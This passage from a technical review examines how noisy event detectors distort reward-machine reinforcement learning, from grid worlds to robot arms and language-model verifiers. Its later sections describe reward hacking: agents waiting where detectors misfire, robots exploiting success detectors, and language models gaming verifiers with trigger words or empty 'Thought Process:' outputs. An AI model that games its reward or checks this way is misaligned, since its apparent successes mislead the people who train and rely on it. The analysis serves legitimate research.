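A misread instruction in SymbolWorld is also harder to notice than a wrong guess in CookieWorld. A CookieWorld agent that hasn't moved on after 400 steps has obviously gone wrong, but at 50% noise, SymbolWorld agents took an average of 22.4 steps to succeed and 22.7 to fail, so episode length wouldn't reveal the failure. The outcome is also worse, because a failed SymbolWorld agent scores below the 0 it would get for doing nothing.

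SymbolWorld agents can also get stuck if the machine receives no instruction. In another of Nodari's attacks, the attacker hid one instruction every time it appeared. Agents needed that instruction in one in nine episodes (about 11.1%) and failed in about 11.5%. The failed episodes ran to the 500-step limit.

### Why the gap is so large

At 10% noise, agents failed 22 times as often in CookieWorld as in SymbolWorld. Nodari and Cerutti attribute the gap partly to SymbolWorld's larger number of possible observations and partly to its more deterministic structure. They add that the noise has to come at exactly the right moment to change the goal.

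The number of propositions explains only a small part of the difference between the two environments. A random replacement is about 1.6 times as likely to be a meaningful one when there are 8 propositions to choose from as when there are 13. A single hallway reading sends a CookieWorld agent to the wrong room with probability η/8, and the first instruction reading makes a SymbolWorld agent fail with probability η/13.

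Timing matters much more. In SymbolWorld, the vulnerable period usually lasts one step, because the first correct reading of the instruction settles the goal and later errors can't change it. In CookieWorld, the machine stays in *somewhere* for the whole walk to the first side room, and the fitted figure of 14 steps accounts for the rest of the gap. SymbolWorld's permanent instruction states therefore protect the agent most of the time. A machine that could revise its goal whenever it received a new instruction would recover from a bad first reading but be open to errors for longer.

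### Deletions alone

Nodari and Cerutti's noise mixes false and missed detections, and one number sets the rate of both, so we can't tell from their results which kind of error does more damage. The thesis partly separates them by testing the same agents with deletions only, where each change leaves a random part of the label, possibly nothing. Later experiments vary the two kinds of error separately.

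| Noise level | CookieWorld failures, mixed noise | CookieWorld failures, deletions only | SymbolWorld failures, mixed noise | SymbolWorld failures, deletions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10% | 15.8% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0% |
| 50% | 54.8% | 11.7% | 7.1% | 0% |

In SymbolWorld, as usual, missing a piece of the instruction only delays the machine. In CookieWorld, however, one missed detection is enough to send the agent away from a cookie it can see. If the agent enters the cookie's room and the detector misses the cookie, the label contains only the room's name, which the machine treats as proof that the cookie is in the other room.

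This one error can account for nearly all the deletion-only failures. A deletion turns "green room, cookie" into nothing, "green room" or "cookie", with equal probability, and only "green room" changes the machine's state. The agent enters the cookie's room first in half of all episodes, so its overall chance of failing is η / (6 − 4η). This formula, which again has no fitted parameters, gives 1.8% at 10% noise and 12.5% at 50%, slightly above the measured rates.

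The comparison is imperfect because deletion-only noise can remove several events at once and produces this error more often than the mixed noise does. Even so, far fewer agents fail under deletion-only noise.

Label errors may also harm the policy directly, not only through the reward machine. In a third task, where the agent has to fetch keys, Nodari hid the "hallway" label at every step, and the one agent tested never left the hallway. No transition in that machine depends on "hallway" alone, so the policy probably also receives the labels directly. That could also explain why deletions slowed successful SymbolWorld agents from 19 steps to 22, a larger slowdown than a short delay in reading the instruction would cause.

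### No chance to adapt

With perfect labels, an agent is never in an empty green room while its machine is in the state *in green*. QRM reuses each experience to update the policies for other machine states, but the failures show that this did not teach the agents to go back to the button. The success rates therefore measure how agents handle noise they did not train with, and agents trained with noise might do considerably better.

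The agents would probably improve more in CookieWorld. There the agent can see that the room is empty when the machine state indicates otherwise, so it has all the information it needs to learn to press the button again. In SymbolWorld, the contradiction is visible only in the orange room. Once the agent leaves, its only record of the instruction is the wrong machine state, and both side rooms contain all three symbols whatever the instruction was.

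Nodari and Cerutti later worked with Parac and colleagues on agents that train with noisy labels and track a belief over machine states. Those agents performed about as well as ones with handcrafted machines and better than ones that used a recurrent neural network for memory.

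## OfficeWorld: rare events, long episodes and spurious completion

Parac and colleagues trained most of their noisy-label agents in OfficeWorld, the 12 × 9 building of the coffee task. Only two of its 108 cells contain a coffee machine, so even a good sensor is unreliable when it reports coffee.

### Why a 99% sensor is so often wrong

Suppose an agent with the 99% coffee sensor from the earlier example visits every cell once. The two coffee cells produce 1.98 correct reports on average, and the other 106 cells produce 1.06 false ones. So 99% of the sensor's readings are right, but only 65% of its coffee reports are. Bayes' rule gives the same figure. If s is both the sensitivity and the specificity, and π is the share of steps on which the agent is at a coffee machine, then

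P(coffee | report) = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)).

There is only one office cell, so with the same sensor quality an office report is right 48% of the time. The example map in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) also has six decoration cells, so a decoration report would be right 85% of the time.

These figures depend on where the agent goes. Parac and colleagues set π from how often each proposition occurs in the environment. A trained agent that walks straight to the coffee might spend one step in 15 there, in which case 88% of its coffee reports would be right. If an agent never goes near a coffee machine, all its coffee reports are false, but the formula still gives each one a 65% chance of being right.

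### What 80% confidence means

The experiments set "sensor confidence" to 100%, 90% or 80%. The 2026 paper describes these levels both as accuracy, where 80% means a 20% error rate, and as posterior probabilities, the chance that a report is right. If 80% were the sensitivity and specificity, the agent would get a false coffee report about every five steps. If it is the posterior, one coffee report in five is false, and reports are rare.

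The posterior reading fits the results much better. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.8, only 7% of coffee reports would be right and a cut-off of 0.7 would reject them all, yet agents did well with that cut-off. The earlier paper by Parać and colleagues uses "sensor confidence" to mean sensitivity and specificity, which they tuned to reach posteriors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5.

A posterior of 0.8 for coffee requires a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.995. The table gives the corresponding α for each sensor, assuming independent errors and the cell counts on the example map. (The experiments used random maps, so the counts may have differed.)

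| Event | Cells | α at 80% confidence | False report within 20 steps | False report within 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 2 | 0.47% | 9% | 90% |
| Office | 1 | 0.23% | 5% | 69% |
| Decoration | 6 | 1.45% | 25% | 99.9% |

Coffee episodes last at most 500 steps. An agent that wanders that long early in training will almost certainly get a false coffee report, while a trained agent that finishes in 20 steps usually won't. The decoration sensor misfires most often because decorations are the most common of the three events, so it can make more false reports and still have 80% of its reports be correct.

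### Rewards computed from belief

Parac and colleagues assume that the true outcome of an episode is known, but their algorithm does not train the policy on it. The reward for each step comes from the agent's belief about the machine state:

reward = (rise in belief in *done*) − (rise in belief in *broken*).

Here *done* is the machine's accepting state and *broken* is its rejecting state, which it enters when the agent steps on a decoration. The formula follows from a machine that gives a reward of 1 for entering *done*, −1 for entering *broken*, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward at a step is the probability that moves into *done* minus the probability that moves into *broken*. Both states are absorbing, so no probability leaves them, and the amount that moves into each equals the increase in belief in that state.

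Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final belief in *done* minus the final belief in *broken*. Detection errors therefore change the main reward as well as the extra rewards that guide learning. Latching also prevents belief in *done* from falling, so the agent keeps its reward even when later readings show that a delivery was false.

An episode ends when the environment signals success or failure, when belief in *done* and *broken* together reaches 0.5, or when time runs out. Suppose all the sensors have 80% confidence and the agent has done nothing:

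1. The coffee sensor misfires. Belief in *has coffee* rises to about 0.80, and the reward is 0.
2. Some steps later, the office sensor misfires. Four-fifths of that 0.80 moves to *done*, so belief in *done* is 0.64.
3. The agent receives 0.64, and the episode ends because the belief is above 0.5.

A real delivery with one correct report of each event also gives 0.64. The policy's reward is the same in both cases. Li and colleagues instead compute the reward from the true labels, so an imaginary delivery gets no reward.

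The algorithm does use the true outcome to help decide when the agent needs a new reward machine. After each episode, it takes the negative logarithm of the belief assigned to the true outcome. This gives −ln 0.36, or about 1.0, for the imaginary delivery and about 0.45 for the real one. If the average since the last update exceeds 0.6, the algorithm looks for a better machine.

### A learned machine that beat the correct one

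The method, Prob-IRM, starts with a machine that never leaves its first state. It turns each noisy history into ten possible histories by including each proposition at random, according to its posterior probability. The ILASP program then searches for a machine that explains these histories. Each unexplained history and each extra rule in the machine adds a penalty, so ILASP can leave a rare misreading unexplained instead of adding an edge for it.

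In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, except in a task that began with coffee or mail in either order, where both of those sensors were noisy. On both delivery tasks, agents with learned reward machines did about as well as agents with handcrafted ones but took longer to train. On the hardest task, visiting four locations in order, performance fell at 80% confidence because of one difficult random seed.

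Parac and colleagues compared these agents with ISA, an older method that treats every sensor reading as correct when learning a machine and then uses hard tracking. In OfficeWorld, ISA did well with perfect sensors and much worse with noisy ones, and on the four-location task it failed to converge under noise. At every noise level, Prob-IRM also solved three tasks in WaterWorld, where the agent has to touch moving coloured balls.

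Parac and colleagues then ran the coffee task with noise on the coffee, office and decoration sensors together. The learned machine did better than the correct handcrafted one. They explain that, with the handcrafted machine, every step carries some chance of a false move into *done*. The belief that the machine is in *done* therefore builds up over the episode and can end it too soon. This belief grew more slowly with the learned machine, so fewer episodes ended early and the policy was easier to learn.

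The belief rises at every step, but very little without false reports. If no sensor reported anything for 500 steps, the belief in *done* would be about 0.02%. False reports must therefore cause most of the early endings. Ignoring decorations, an idle agent has a 48% chance of getting a false coffee report and later a false office report within 500 steps. The handcrafted machine also has an edge directly to *done* for when coffee and office are reported at the same step, but this would happen in only about 0.5% of such episodes.

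This explanation covers only belief in *done*, so it probably understates how much decorations matter. One false decoration report moves 0.8 of the belief to *broken*, which ends the episode at once with a reward of −0.8. With a 1.45% chance per step, this would happen after 69 steps on average. A learned machine that was slower to enter *broken* would have had a large advantage.

The extra rewards, which depend on how many edges separate each state from *done*, may also have favoured the learned machine. Because of the direct edge, the handcrafted machine's *no coffee yet* and *has coffee* are both one edge away, so the agent gets no extra reward for fetching coffee. A learned machine without that edge would give that reward. But it would have helped just as much when only the coffee sensor was noisy, and the learned machine had no such advantage there.

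The training examples suggest how the algorithm could learn a more cautious machine. If false readings end an episode before the task is complete, the algorithm stores that history as unfinished, and ILASP penalizes any machine that accepts it. The handcrafted machine is correct for true labels but stays fixed whatever these histories contain, and a different machine can be better when labels are noisy.

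### Longer tasks

Parac and colleagues also varied the number of locations the agent had to visit in order, with sensor confidence at 80%. Agents performed well on sequences of up to three locations. Performance began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five.

They attribute the drop to learning the machine. The longer the task, the less likely the agent is to record a successful history without errors, and ILASP needs such histories to find the right machine. If each location produces one correct report, a sampled history includes all of them with probability 0.8^k, where k is the number of locations:

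| Locations | Sampled histories that include every visit | Belief in *done* after a real success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 51% | 51% |
| 4 | 41% | 41% |
| 5 | 33% | 33% |

The columns match because both multiply the same posteriors. This assumes every sensor is noisy and ignores false reports. So even with the correct machine, an agent that visits five locations once each gets a reward of only 0.33 for a complete success. The machine's score for the true outcome is also poor enough to trigger a search for a new machine, although the algorithm keeps the old machine unless the new one explains the examples better.

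The computing time also suggests that the machine is hard to learn. On the four-location task, ILASP took 0.2% of the training time on average with perfect sensors and 27% at 80% confidence. In one run it took 75%.

Spurious progress is a less likely cause of the sharp drop. In an ordered task, only the sensor for the next location can advance the machine. If each location is a single cell, the chance of a false advance is 0.23% per step, or about 9% over 40 steps. That would hurt a trained agent, but not enough to explain the drop. Longer sequences are also harder to complete by chance, even with perfect sensors, so some of the difficulty at five locations may not come from noise. Without reported results for a handcrafted machine, we can't separate these causes.

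### Can an agent profit by standing still?

In Parac and colleagues' example, the agent reaches a coffee machine next to a wall and then walks into the wall twice. It stays in the same cell and gets the same coffee report each time, and its belief in *has coffee* rises from 0.65 to 0.96.

In the coffee task, if the office sensor is perfect, the agent's reward on arrival equals its belief in *has coffee*, so it can get more reward by waiting at the coffee machine. The table compares this gain with the reward lost to discounting during the wait, using the experiments' discount factor of 0.99 and leaving out the walk to the office.

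| Coffee reports | Belief, 99% sensor | Discounted reward | Belief, 80% confidence | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

A learner therefore has a reason to wait for two extra readings, or to step away and come back if there is no wall. This is harmless at a real coffee machine, where it wastes a few steps and strengthens a true belief. It would even help on the longer tasks, where a second reading at each of the first four locations would raise the final belief after a five-location success from 33% to 68%.

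Whether 0.96 is too high depends on the kind of error. If the sensor always gives the same answer in the same cell, repeated reports add no information and the belief should stay at 0.65. If its errors are independent, three coffee reports in a row justify a belief above 0.9999, so 0.96 is too low. With independent errors, the belief becomes too high when readings disagree, because a later "nothing" doesn't lower it.

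With independent errors, an agent could also wait next to the office until the coffee sensor misfires. At 80% confidence this takes 213 steps on average, so the false reward of 0.8 is worth about 0.25 after discounting. Fetching real coffee is better unless it takes more than 110 steps longer, which it almost never would in a building of 108 cells.

A sensor that always reports coffee in one empty cell would be much easier to exploit. The agent could wait there for three readings, walk to the office and receive 0.99, the same reward as for a real delivery. If the empty cell were closer to the office than the coffee machine is, the false delivery would earn a higher discounted reward. The true outcome would reveal the error and prompt a search for a new reward machine, but this might not help, because false and real deliveries would produce the same reports in the same order and no reward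 machine could tell them apart.

For sensors that err at random, the main results support Parac and colleagues' finding that this overconfidence made little practical difference. The agents completed most tasks consistently and did nearly as well on them as agents with handcrafted machines, so overconfidence is unlikely to have reduced their performance much.

The comparison with handcrafted machines can't measure the loss directly, though, because those agents used the same belief update. No experiment compares that update with one that avoids counting repeated readings. Performance is measured as the total reward per episode without the extra guiding rewards, but the paper does not make clear whether this is the belief-based reward or the true outcome. If it is the belief-based reward, false deliveries count as successes.

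In one experiment, Parac and colleagues came closer to the dangerous case by replacing the random sensors with linear classifiers trained on observations from 1,000 random episodes. Such a classifier always gives the same output for the same observation, which in OfficeWorld is the agent's position, so its errors presumably recur in the same cells. Agents with learned and handcrafted machines both ended up performing suboptimally, and the learned machine was only slightly worse.

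Repeated readings may have contributed to this, but some of the classifiers were also poor. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.94 for coffee but only 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. Counting only the first reading in each cell, as Li and colleagues did in Gold Mining, would show how much of the loss came from repetition.

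## When the detector pays the reward: false positives and false negatives compared

In OfficeWorld, the agent's reward was the change in its belief about the outcome, so an uncertain report produced less reward than a certain one. A simpler method is to give the full reward whenever the detector's reports move the machine along a rewarded transition. The agent can then learn to seek out false positives, unlike in Gold Mining, where delivering pyrite produced no reward. The damage depends heavily on whether the detector can trigger the reward at every step or only once.

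### A reward that comes at every step

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 at each step where the detector reports p, whatever happened earlier. This reward is memoryless. If α and β are the same everywhere, the expected reward for a step is

α + (1 − α − β)r,

where r is 1 if p holds and 0 if it doesn't. Over an episode of T steps in which p holds for N steps, the expected total is αT + (1 − α − β)N.

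If T is fixed, every policy collects the same αT from false reports, so a policy that spends more time at p still earns more as long as α + β is below 1. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the errors halve the difference in reward between any two policies, and the agent needs more episodes to detect it. When α + β equals 1, the reports contain no information, and above 1 the ranking reverses.

The fixed length is essential because, if reaching p ends the episode, an agent with α = 0.01 can stay away for 500 steps and collect five false rewards on average, while an agent that goes straight to p gets only one real reward.

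### A reward that comes once

The reward machine for "eventually p" gives a reward only the first time the detector reports p, so the agent receives the same reward for a false positive as for actually achieving p, and it can get a false positive by waiting.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent can walk to p and earn the reward on step 20. At the start of the episode, this is worth 0.99^19, or 0.83. But where the agent starts, the detector has a false-positive rate of 0.05, perhaps because of a flickering reflection. If the agent stays there, the expected discounted reward is

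0.05 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.84.

Staying put is therefore slightly better than doing the task. The table compares the two kinds of reward, assuming the detector makes no errors elsewhere and episodes have no time limit.

| | Reward at every step | Reward once |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to p and stay there | 83 | 0.83 |
| Stay at the bad spot, α = 0.05 | 5 | 0.84 |
| α at which the bad spot is as good as p | 0.83 | 0.045 |

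With the memoryless reward, the detector would have to misfire on 83% of readings at the bad spot for that spot to compete with p, because p also gives a reward at every step. When the reward comes only once, a misfire rate of about 4.5% is enough.

The break-even rate falls as the real task gets longer. It is about 0.10 if the agent can reach p on step 10, and about 0.015 if it can't reach p until step 50. A time limit raises the break-even rate. With a limit of 50 steps, waiting at the bad spot is worth 0.80, a little less than walking to p.

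A low average error rate does not protect against this. In a building the size of OfficeWorld, with one such spot among 108 cells and no false reports elsewhere, the average α is below 0.0005, and a test on randomly chosen cells would find almost no errors. False negatives at the real goal hardly affect the comparison. With β = 0.1, an agent that waits at p for another reading loses less than 0.001 of the value of its walk.

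If α is 0.05 everywhere, walking to p is still the better plan, because the agent can also receive false reports on the way. But walking is worth 0.89 and staying put 0.84, a difference of only 0.05, compared with 0.83 for a perfect detector. A penalty of 0.005 per move, a quarter of the penalty in Gold Mining, would make staying put better. If the reward were memoryless, the same errors would reduce the difference by only 5%.

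For ordered goals, even uniform errors can reverse the ranking. In OfficeWorld, waiting by the office for a false coffee report was a poor plan because the sensor rarely misfired. It becomes the better plan if α is 0.05 for coffee, the office sensor is perfect, and the agent starts at the office, 20 steps from the coffee machine. Waiting is then worth 0.83, while fetching real coffee earns the reward on step 40 and is worth 0.68. An agent that sets out for the coffee and turns back at the first false report averages 0.79.

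Exploration can also favour the false reward before the agent has learned to compare it with the real one. Suppose an untrained agent reaches the real goal in 1% of episodes but spends ten steps at the bad spot in half of them. It then receives a false reward in about 20% of episodes. Its early experience contains roughly twenty false successes for every real one, and each update makes the agent more likely to visit the bad spot.

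### Flipping a robot arm's rewards

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, varied false positives and false negatives separately. A simulated robot arm had to move its hand to a target position. The true reward was positive if the hand was within a small distance of the target and negative otherwise. They changed each negative reward to positive with a fixed probability in one set of runs, and each positive reward to negative with a fixed probability in the other.

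The arm still learned the task when the false-negative rate was very high. As the false-positive rate rose, performance dropped sharply.

This reward was memoryless, so latching can't explain the result. The expected reward can't explain it either, because the formula treats α and β alike. The likely reason is that the hand spends most of its time away from the target, especially early on. If it is at the target on 1% of steps, a 10% false-positive rate produces about ten false rewards for every real one, while a 10% false-negative rate removes only one real reward in ten. With enough noisy samples, the agent would average out the false rewards, but it has only a limited number to learn from.

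The learning algorithm also made false negatives less harmful than usual. It used goal relabelling, which treats a position the hand reached in a failed attempt as if it had been the target. This gives the agent many positive examples even if it rarely reaches the original target. Lin and colleagues also ran each experiment with only two random seeds, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the asymmetry than for its size.

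They then designed a reward with no false positives, which is positive only when the robot's camera image exactly matches an image of the goal. Almost every real success is then a false negative, but the resulting delay is limited if learning works. Suppose the shortest route to the goal area takes t steps and crossing the area takes at most d. The best policy for the exact-match reward then reaches the goal area within t + d steps. For a goal 20 steps away that takes two steps to cross, the delay is at most 10%. The harm from a false positive has no such limit, because a false positive can occur anywhere.

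### Keeping the order in Montezuma's Revenge

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied agents that receive extra rewards for following written instructions. A vision-language model compares what the agent has done with the current instruction and gives a higher reward for a closer match. A pointer tracks the current instruction and, in the two existing methods they tested, moves to the next one once the rewards for that instruction add up to 2.0.

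The pointer works like an ordered reward machine because it only moves forward. If the model wrongly gives some behaviour 0.5 per step, the agent will complete the instruction by repeating that behaviour for four steps.

To separate the effect of false positives from the other faults of these models, Huang and colleagues simulated the reward model for the first rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*. In this Atari game, the player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before leaving through a door. The simulated model read the player's position directly from the game. It came in three versions:

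- The perfect version rewarded each subgoal only after the agent had completed all the earlier ones.
- The false-positive version also kept the subgoals in order, but gave a small reward whenever the agent came within a certain radius of the current one.
- The order-blind version rewarded later subgoals even if the agent had skipped earlier ones.

Most of the agents also received an exploration bonus, a separate reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The learning score in the table is the area under the reward curve, which is higher for agents that learn sooner.

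| Exploration bonus | Instruction reward | Learning score | Agents reaching the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | – | 0% |
| No | Perfect | 0.287 | 100% |
| Yes | None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Yes | Perfect | 0.608 | 100% |
| Yes | False positives, order kept | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Yes | Order ignored | 0.051 | 16.7% |

False positives still did harm when the order was kept. The radius around a subgoal could include the air beside a ledge, and agents that received these false rewards fell off cliffs more often. Like the flickering reflection, these errors recur in the same places, so the agent can learn to seek them out.

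When the order of the subgoals no longer mattered, agents pursued the reward for the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without the key that opens it. Completing every subgoal would still have earned the maximum reward, so the best policy had not changed, but the agents didn't find it in the time available. A reward can therefore rank policies correctly and still be very hard to learn from.

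Huang and colleagues treat the agents with no instruction reward as the case where every reward is a false negative. Those agents all reached the exit if they had the exploration bonus, so the paper concludes that false positives are worse. The comparison is fair in that it sets a partial false-positive problem against the most extreme false-negative one. But losing every instruction reward could hardly do these agents much harm, because the instructions helped them so little. With the bonus alone, the agent found a shortcut, jumping straight to a rope instead of taking the ladder and conveyor belt in the instructions. Adding perfect rewards raised its learning score only from 0.550 to 0.608, which is within the spread between runs.

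The result was the opposite for agents without the bonus. All of them reached the exit with perfect instruction rewards, but none did without instruction rewards, which is a false-negative rate of 100% by the same definition. These false negatives stopped the agents from learning anything, a worse effect than false positives had on the agents with the bonus.

In a second test, Huang and colleagues removed x% of the rewarded states or added one-off rewards of 0.1 in places covering x% of the map. The added rewards hurt more, but the two percentages aren't comparable because one is a share of the rewarded states and the other is a share of everywhere the agent can go.

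The paper's theoretical argument also proves less than the experiments show. An existing theorem limits how much the extra rewards can distort learning if they never overestimate how well the agent is doing. A single overestimate can break this condition and remove the guarantee, but that doesn't prove that performance gets worse.

In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, one of the trained reward models had a precision of 98% on test data, but agents that used it scored 9.4, compared with 16.8 for agents with no instruction reward. This was partly because the instructions were a fixed list that did not account for events such as a zombie attack. But the agents also reached situations unlike those in the test data, where false positives were more common.

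### When false negatives stop learning

False negatives do little harm only if the agent still receives some real rewards. When success is rare, the agent may earn so few rewards that missing even one matters.

Suppose an untrained robot has time for 85 attempts, each with a 5% chance of success. If it doesn't improve, the chance that it never receives a reward is 1% with a perfect detector, 12% with β = 0.5, and 65% with β = 0.9. In the last case, most robots would have no reward to learn from, however good the learning algorithm. A false-positive rate of a few percent would at least leave the real successes in the data, though mixed with false ones.

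More attempts don't help if the detector misses the same kind of success every time, as with the camera that faced away from the traffic light.

Lin and colleagues ran into this problem on a real robot arm. With the exact-match reward and ordinary goal relabelling, the robot did much worse than with the true reward, and its learning eventually diverged. They blame the large number of negative rewards, many of them false. After they made two changes, the robot did about as well as with the true reward. They relabelled 45% of the training examples with the position the hand had just reached, so that almost half the rewards were positive. They also discarded examples with a negative reward if the agent's value estimate suggested that it was already at the goal.

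### Success detectors on real robots

A learned reward model can score a robot's attempt once, after it has finished, or check for success throughout the attempt and stop it when the model detects success. Only the second method latches, meaning that later checks can't reverse a detection. It also gives the model many more chances to be wrong.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a vision-language model to give a video of an attempt a single score from 1 to 5, then used the model to train a robot arm on two tasks. Each attempt lasted at most 70 steps and received one reward at the end.

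| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |

The percentages are success rates over 20 trials. RoboReward was good enough to train on, though not as good as a person. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, made both kinds of error. It gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that had left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened it. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two errors.

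*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) compares the reward model of that name with a smaller version of RoboReward in a latching set-up, where an attempt ends when the reward model detects success. A robot arm had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. Success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. During training, RoboReward made 6 correct detections of success and 45 false ones, often because the robot had picked up the wrong object. Robometer made 18 correct detections and no false ones.

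In a second task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. When the detector reported success in the first stage, the robot moved to the second, as in the machine for "first a, then b". Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward. The robot tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often gave this the highest score. After training, the robot dropped corn in various parts of the dish rack.

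The reward scheme let the robot benefit from a false detection in the first stage even if it never finished the task. The robot lost 2 points per step in the first stage and 1 in the second, before the model's score of up to 1 point was added back. Each stage lasted at most 200 steps. Without the score or discounting, a robot that never left the first stage would lose 400 points. One that dropped the corn beside the pot at step 50, advanced by mistake and then failed to place the lid would lose 300.

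The two RoboReward results don't isolate the effect of latching, because the robots, tasks and model sizes differ. Lee and colleagues also designed the model to judge whole attempts, while Liang and colleagues used it on attempts still in progress, which may have caused many of the false positives. Robometer's advantage may come partly from its more detailed step-by-step rewards as well as its better success detection.

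Robometer also produces false positives. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that training with Robometer's rewards on a simulated drawer task made robots succeed more often, but also made them act on the wrong object more often. This happened in all five initial training runs, and RoboReward had the same effect. Training with the simulator's true reward increased successes without increasing wrong-object failures. A rising success rate therefore doesn't show that a detector's false positives are harmless.

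*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) varied the two errors separately in a system that latches, although its detector doesn't provide a reward. A vision-language model gives a robot one command at a time, and a success detector determines when to move on to the next. Error rates of 10% did no harm. At 30% and 50%, false positives reduced performance drastically, probably because the system moved on from unfinished commands, and false negatives had a moderate effect. The paper includes the caveat that its false negatives were independent, so the detector soon got another chance to detect the success. A real detector might repeatedly miss the same success and leave the robot stuck on a finished command.

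### Verifiers for language models

Language models now learn much of their mathematics and programming from a similar kind of reward. The model writes several answers to a question, a program called a verifier checks each one, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. The verifier might compare the answer with a key, run the code on tests, or use another language model to judge the answer. It normally checks each finished answer once, so the reward doesn't latch.

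*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. It uses the formula given for the memoryless reward, but applies it to answers instead of steps. Training compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, which cancels the constant α and leaves the true difference multiplied by 1 − α − β. The formula therefore predicts slower learning when this factor is positive, no learning when it is zero and collapse when it is negative. Experiments with randomly flipped rewards mostly match these predictions. In one, a model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 76% when none were flipped.

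Random false positives and false negatives do about equal damage in some of these experiments. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on programming tasks with 25 combinations of the two rates. The best score in each run was 0.878 with 50% false positives and 5% false negatives, and 0.896 with the rates swapped. When the lower rate was 15% instead of 5%, the score was higher with more false positives (0.886) than with more false negatives (0.860). These are mostly single runs, so small differences mean little. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also used programming tasks and found false positives modestly more harmful. With the factor at 0.3, models scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 for a correct verifier.

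The results are very different when the model can cause the false positive itself. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the verifier accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "python", 0.6% of answers were correct, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. In another study, a language model used as the judge tended to approve answers with a reasoning-style opening. After training, 94% of the outputs were just "Thought Process:". So repeatable false positives can ruin training even without latching, if the model finds them.

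False negatives also do harm here. In one study Gupta and Joshi cover, correcting a rule-based checker's wrong rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. Models sometimes learn to avoid such errors. When a checker rejected correct answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese. But if the checker rejects every answer in some area of the subject, learning in that area stalls.

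Egashira and colleagues also tried a trigger that worked only half the time, and the model did not learn to use it. With one check per answer, such a trigger gives an expected reward of at most 0.5, so the model does better by trying to solve the problem if it has a good chance of succeeding. In a latched task, the agent could keep trying the trigger until it worked. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected return would also be 0.99.

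Programming agents that can resubmit until the tests pass are close to this situation. On a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker looked for patches known to be wrong that still passed the tests. It found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt, and for 28.5% when it could keep trying. The increase is smaller than independent errors would produce over many attempts, because a given set of tests always gives the same result for the same patch. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that train agents with verifiers over long tasks of this kind, so nobody has measured how much retrying would add to the damage during training.

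## Repairing a machine that one false detection can advance

The task "first coffee, then office, never break a vase" is the coffee task with a vase in place of the decorations. If α is 0.01 and β is 0.1 for all three propositions, errors are independent, and an episode lasts up to 500 steps, an agent that does nothing ends in *done* about 25% of the time and in *broken* about 75%. This is because at each of the two stages, a false vase report is about as likely to come first as the false report that advances the machine. An agent that does everything right in 40 steps still has a 33% chance of a false vase report on the way.

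### Several reports in a row

A simple repair is to advance the machine only after three consecutive reports. Three false reports in a row have a probability of one in a million, and 500 steps contain 498 places where such a run could start, so the chance of a false advance is at most about 0.05%. However, this repair causes more missed detections. With β = 0.1, a three-step visit advances the machine only if all three readings are right, which happens 73% of the time.

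| Rule | False trigger within 500 steps | Three-step visit registers | One-step event registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 99% | 99.9% | 90% |
| Two out of three | at most 10% | 97% | 4% |
| Two in a row | at most 5% | 89% | 2% |
| Three in a row | at most 0.05% | 73% | 0.03% |

An agent that can stay put loses little reward by waiting for three reports in a row. This takes 3.7 steps on average, compared with 1.1 for a single report, so coffee and office together take about five steps longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delay reduces the reward by about 5%. The machine also grows from 4 states to 20, because it has to count reports for both the next stage and the vase.

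The three-report rule works less well for the vase. If "a vase is breaking" is true for only one step, the detector has one chance to report it, so the rule practically removes the constraint. A better proposition would be "there are pieces on the floor", which stays true, so the detector can check it repeatedly.

Requiring three reports in a row doesn't help when the detector is always wrong in the same place. If a reflection always looks like a coffee machine, the agent can stand there for three steps and still get the false reward, only two steps later and worth 2% less. The rule does help when the reflection fools the detector only some of the time. In the earlier example of a goal 20 steps away, waiting at a bad spot became as rewarding as walking to the goal when the detector misfired there on 4.5% of readings. Requiring three reports in a row raises that threshold to about 40%.

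Testing can also make the rule look better than it is. An agent that walks through the bad cell gets only one false report, which does not advance the machine, so the error shows up only after the agent has learned during training to stop there.

All of this comes from arithmetic, and none of the reward-machine experiments described so far trained an agent with a run-of-reports rule. Li and colleagues tested something close to its opposite in Gold Mining, where counting only the first dig in each cell removed the benefit of repeating an uninformative reading.

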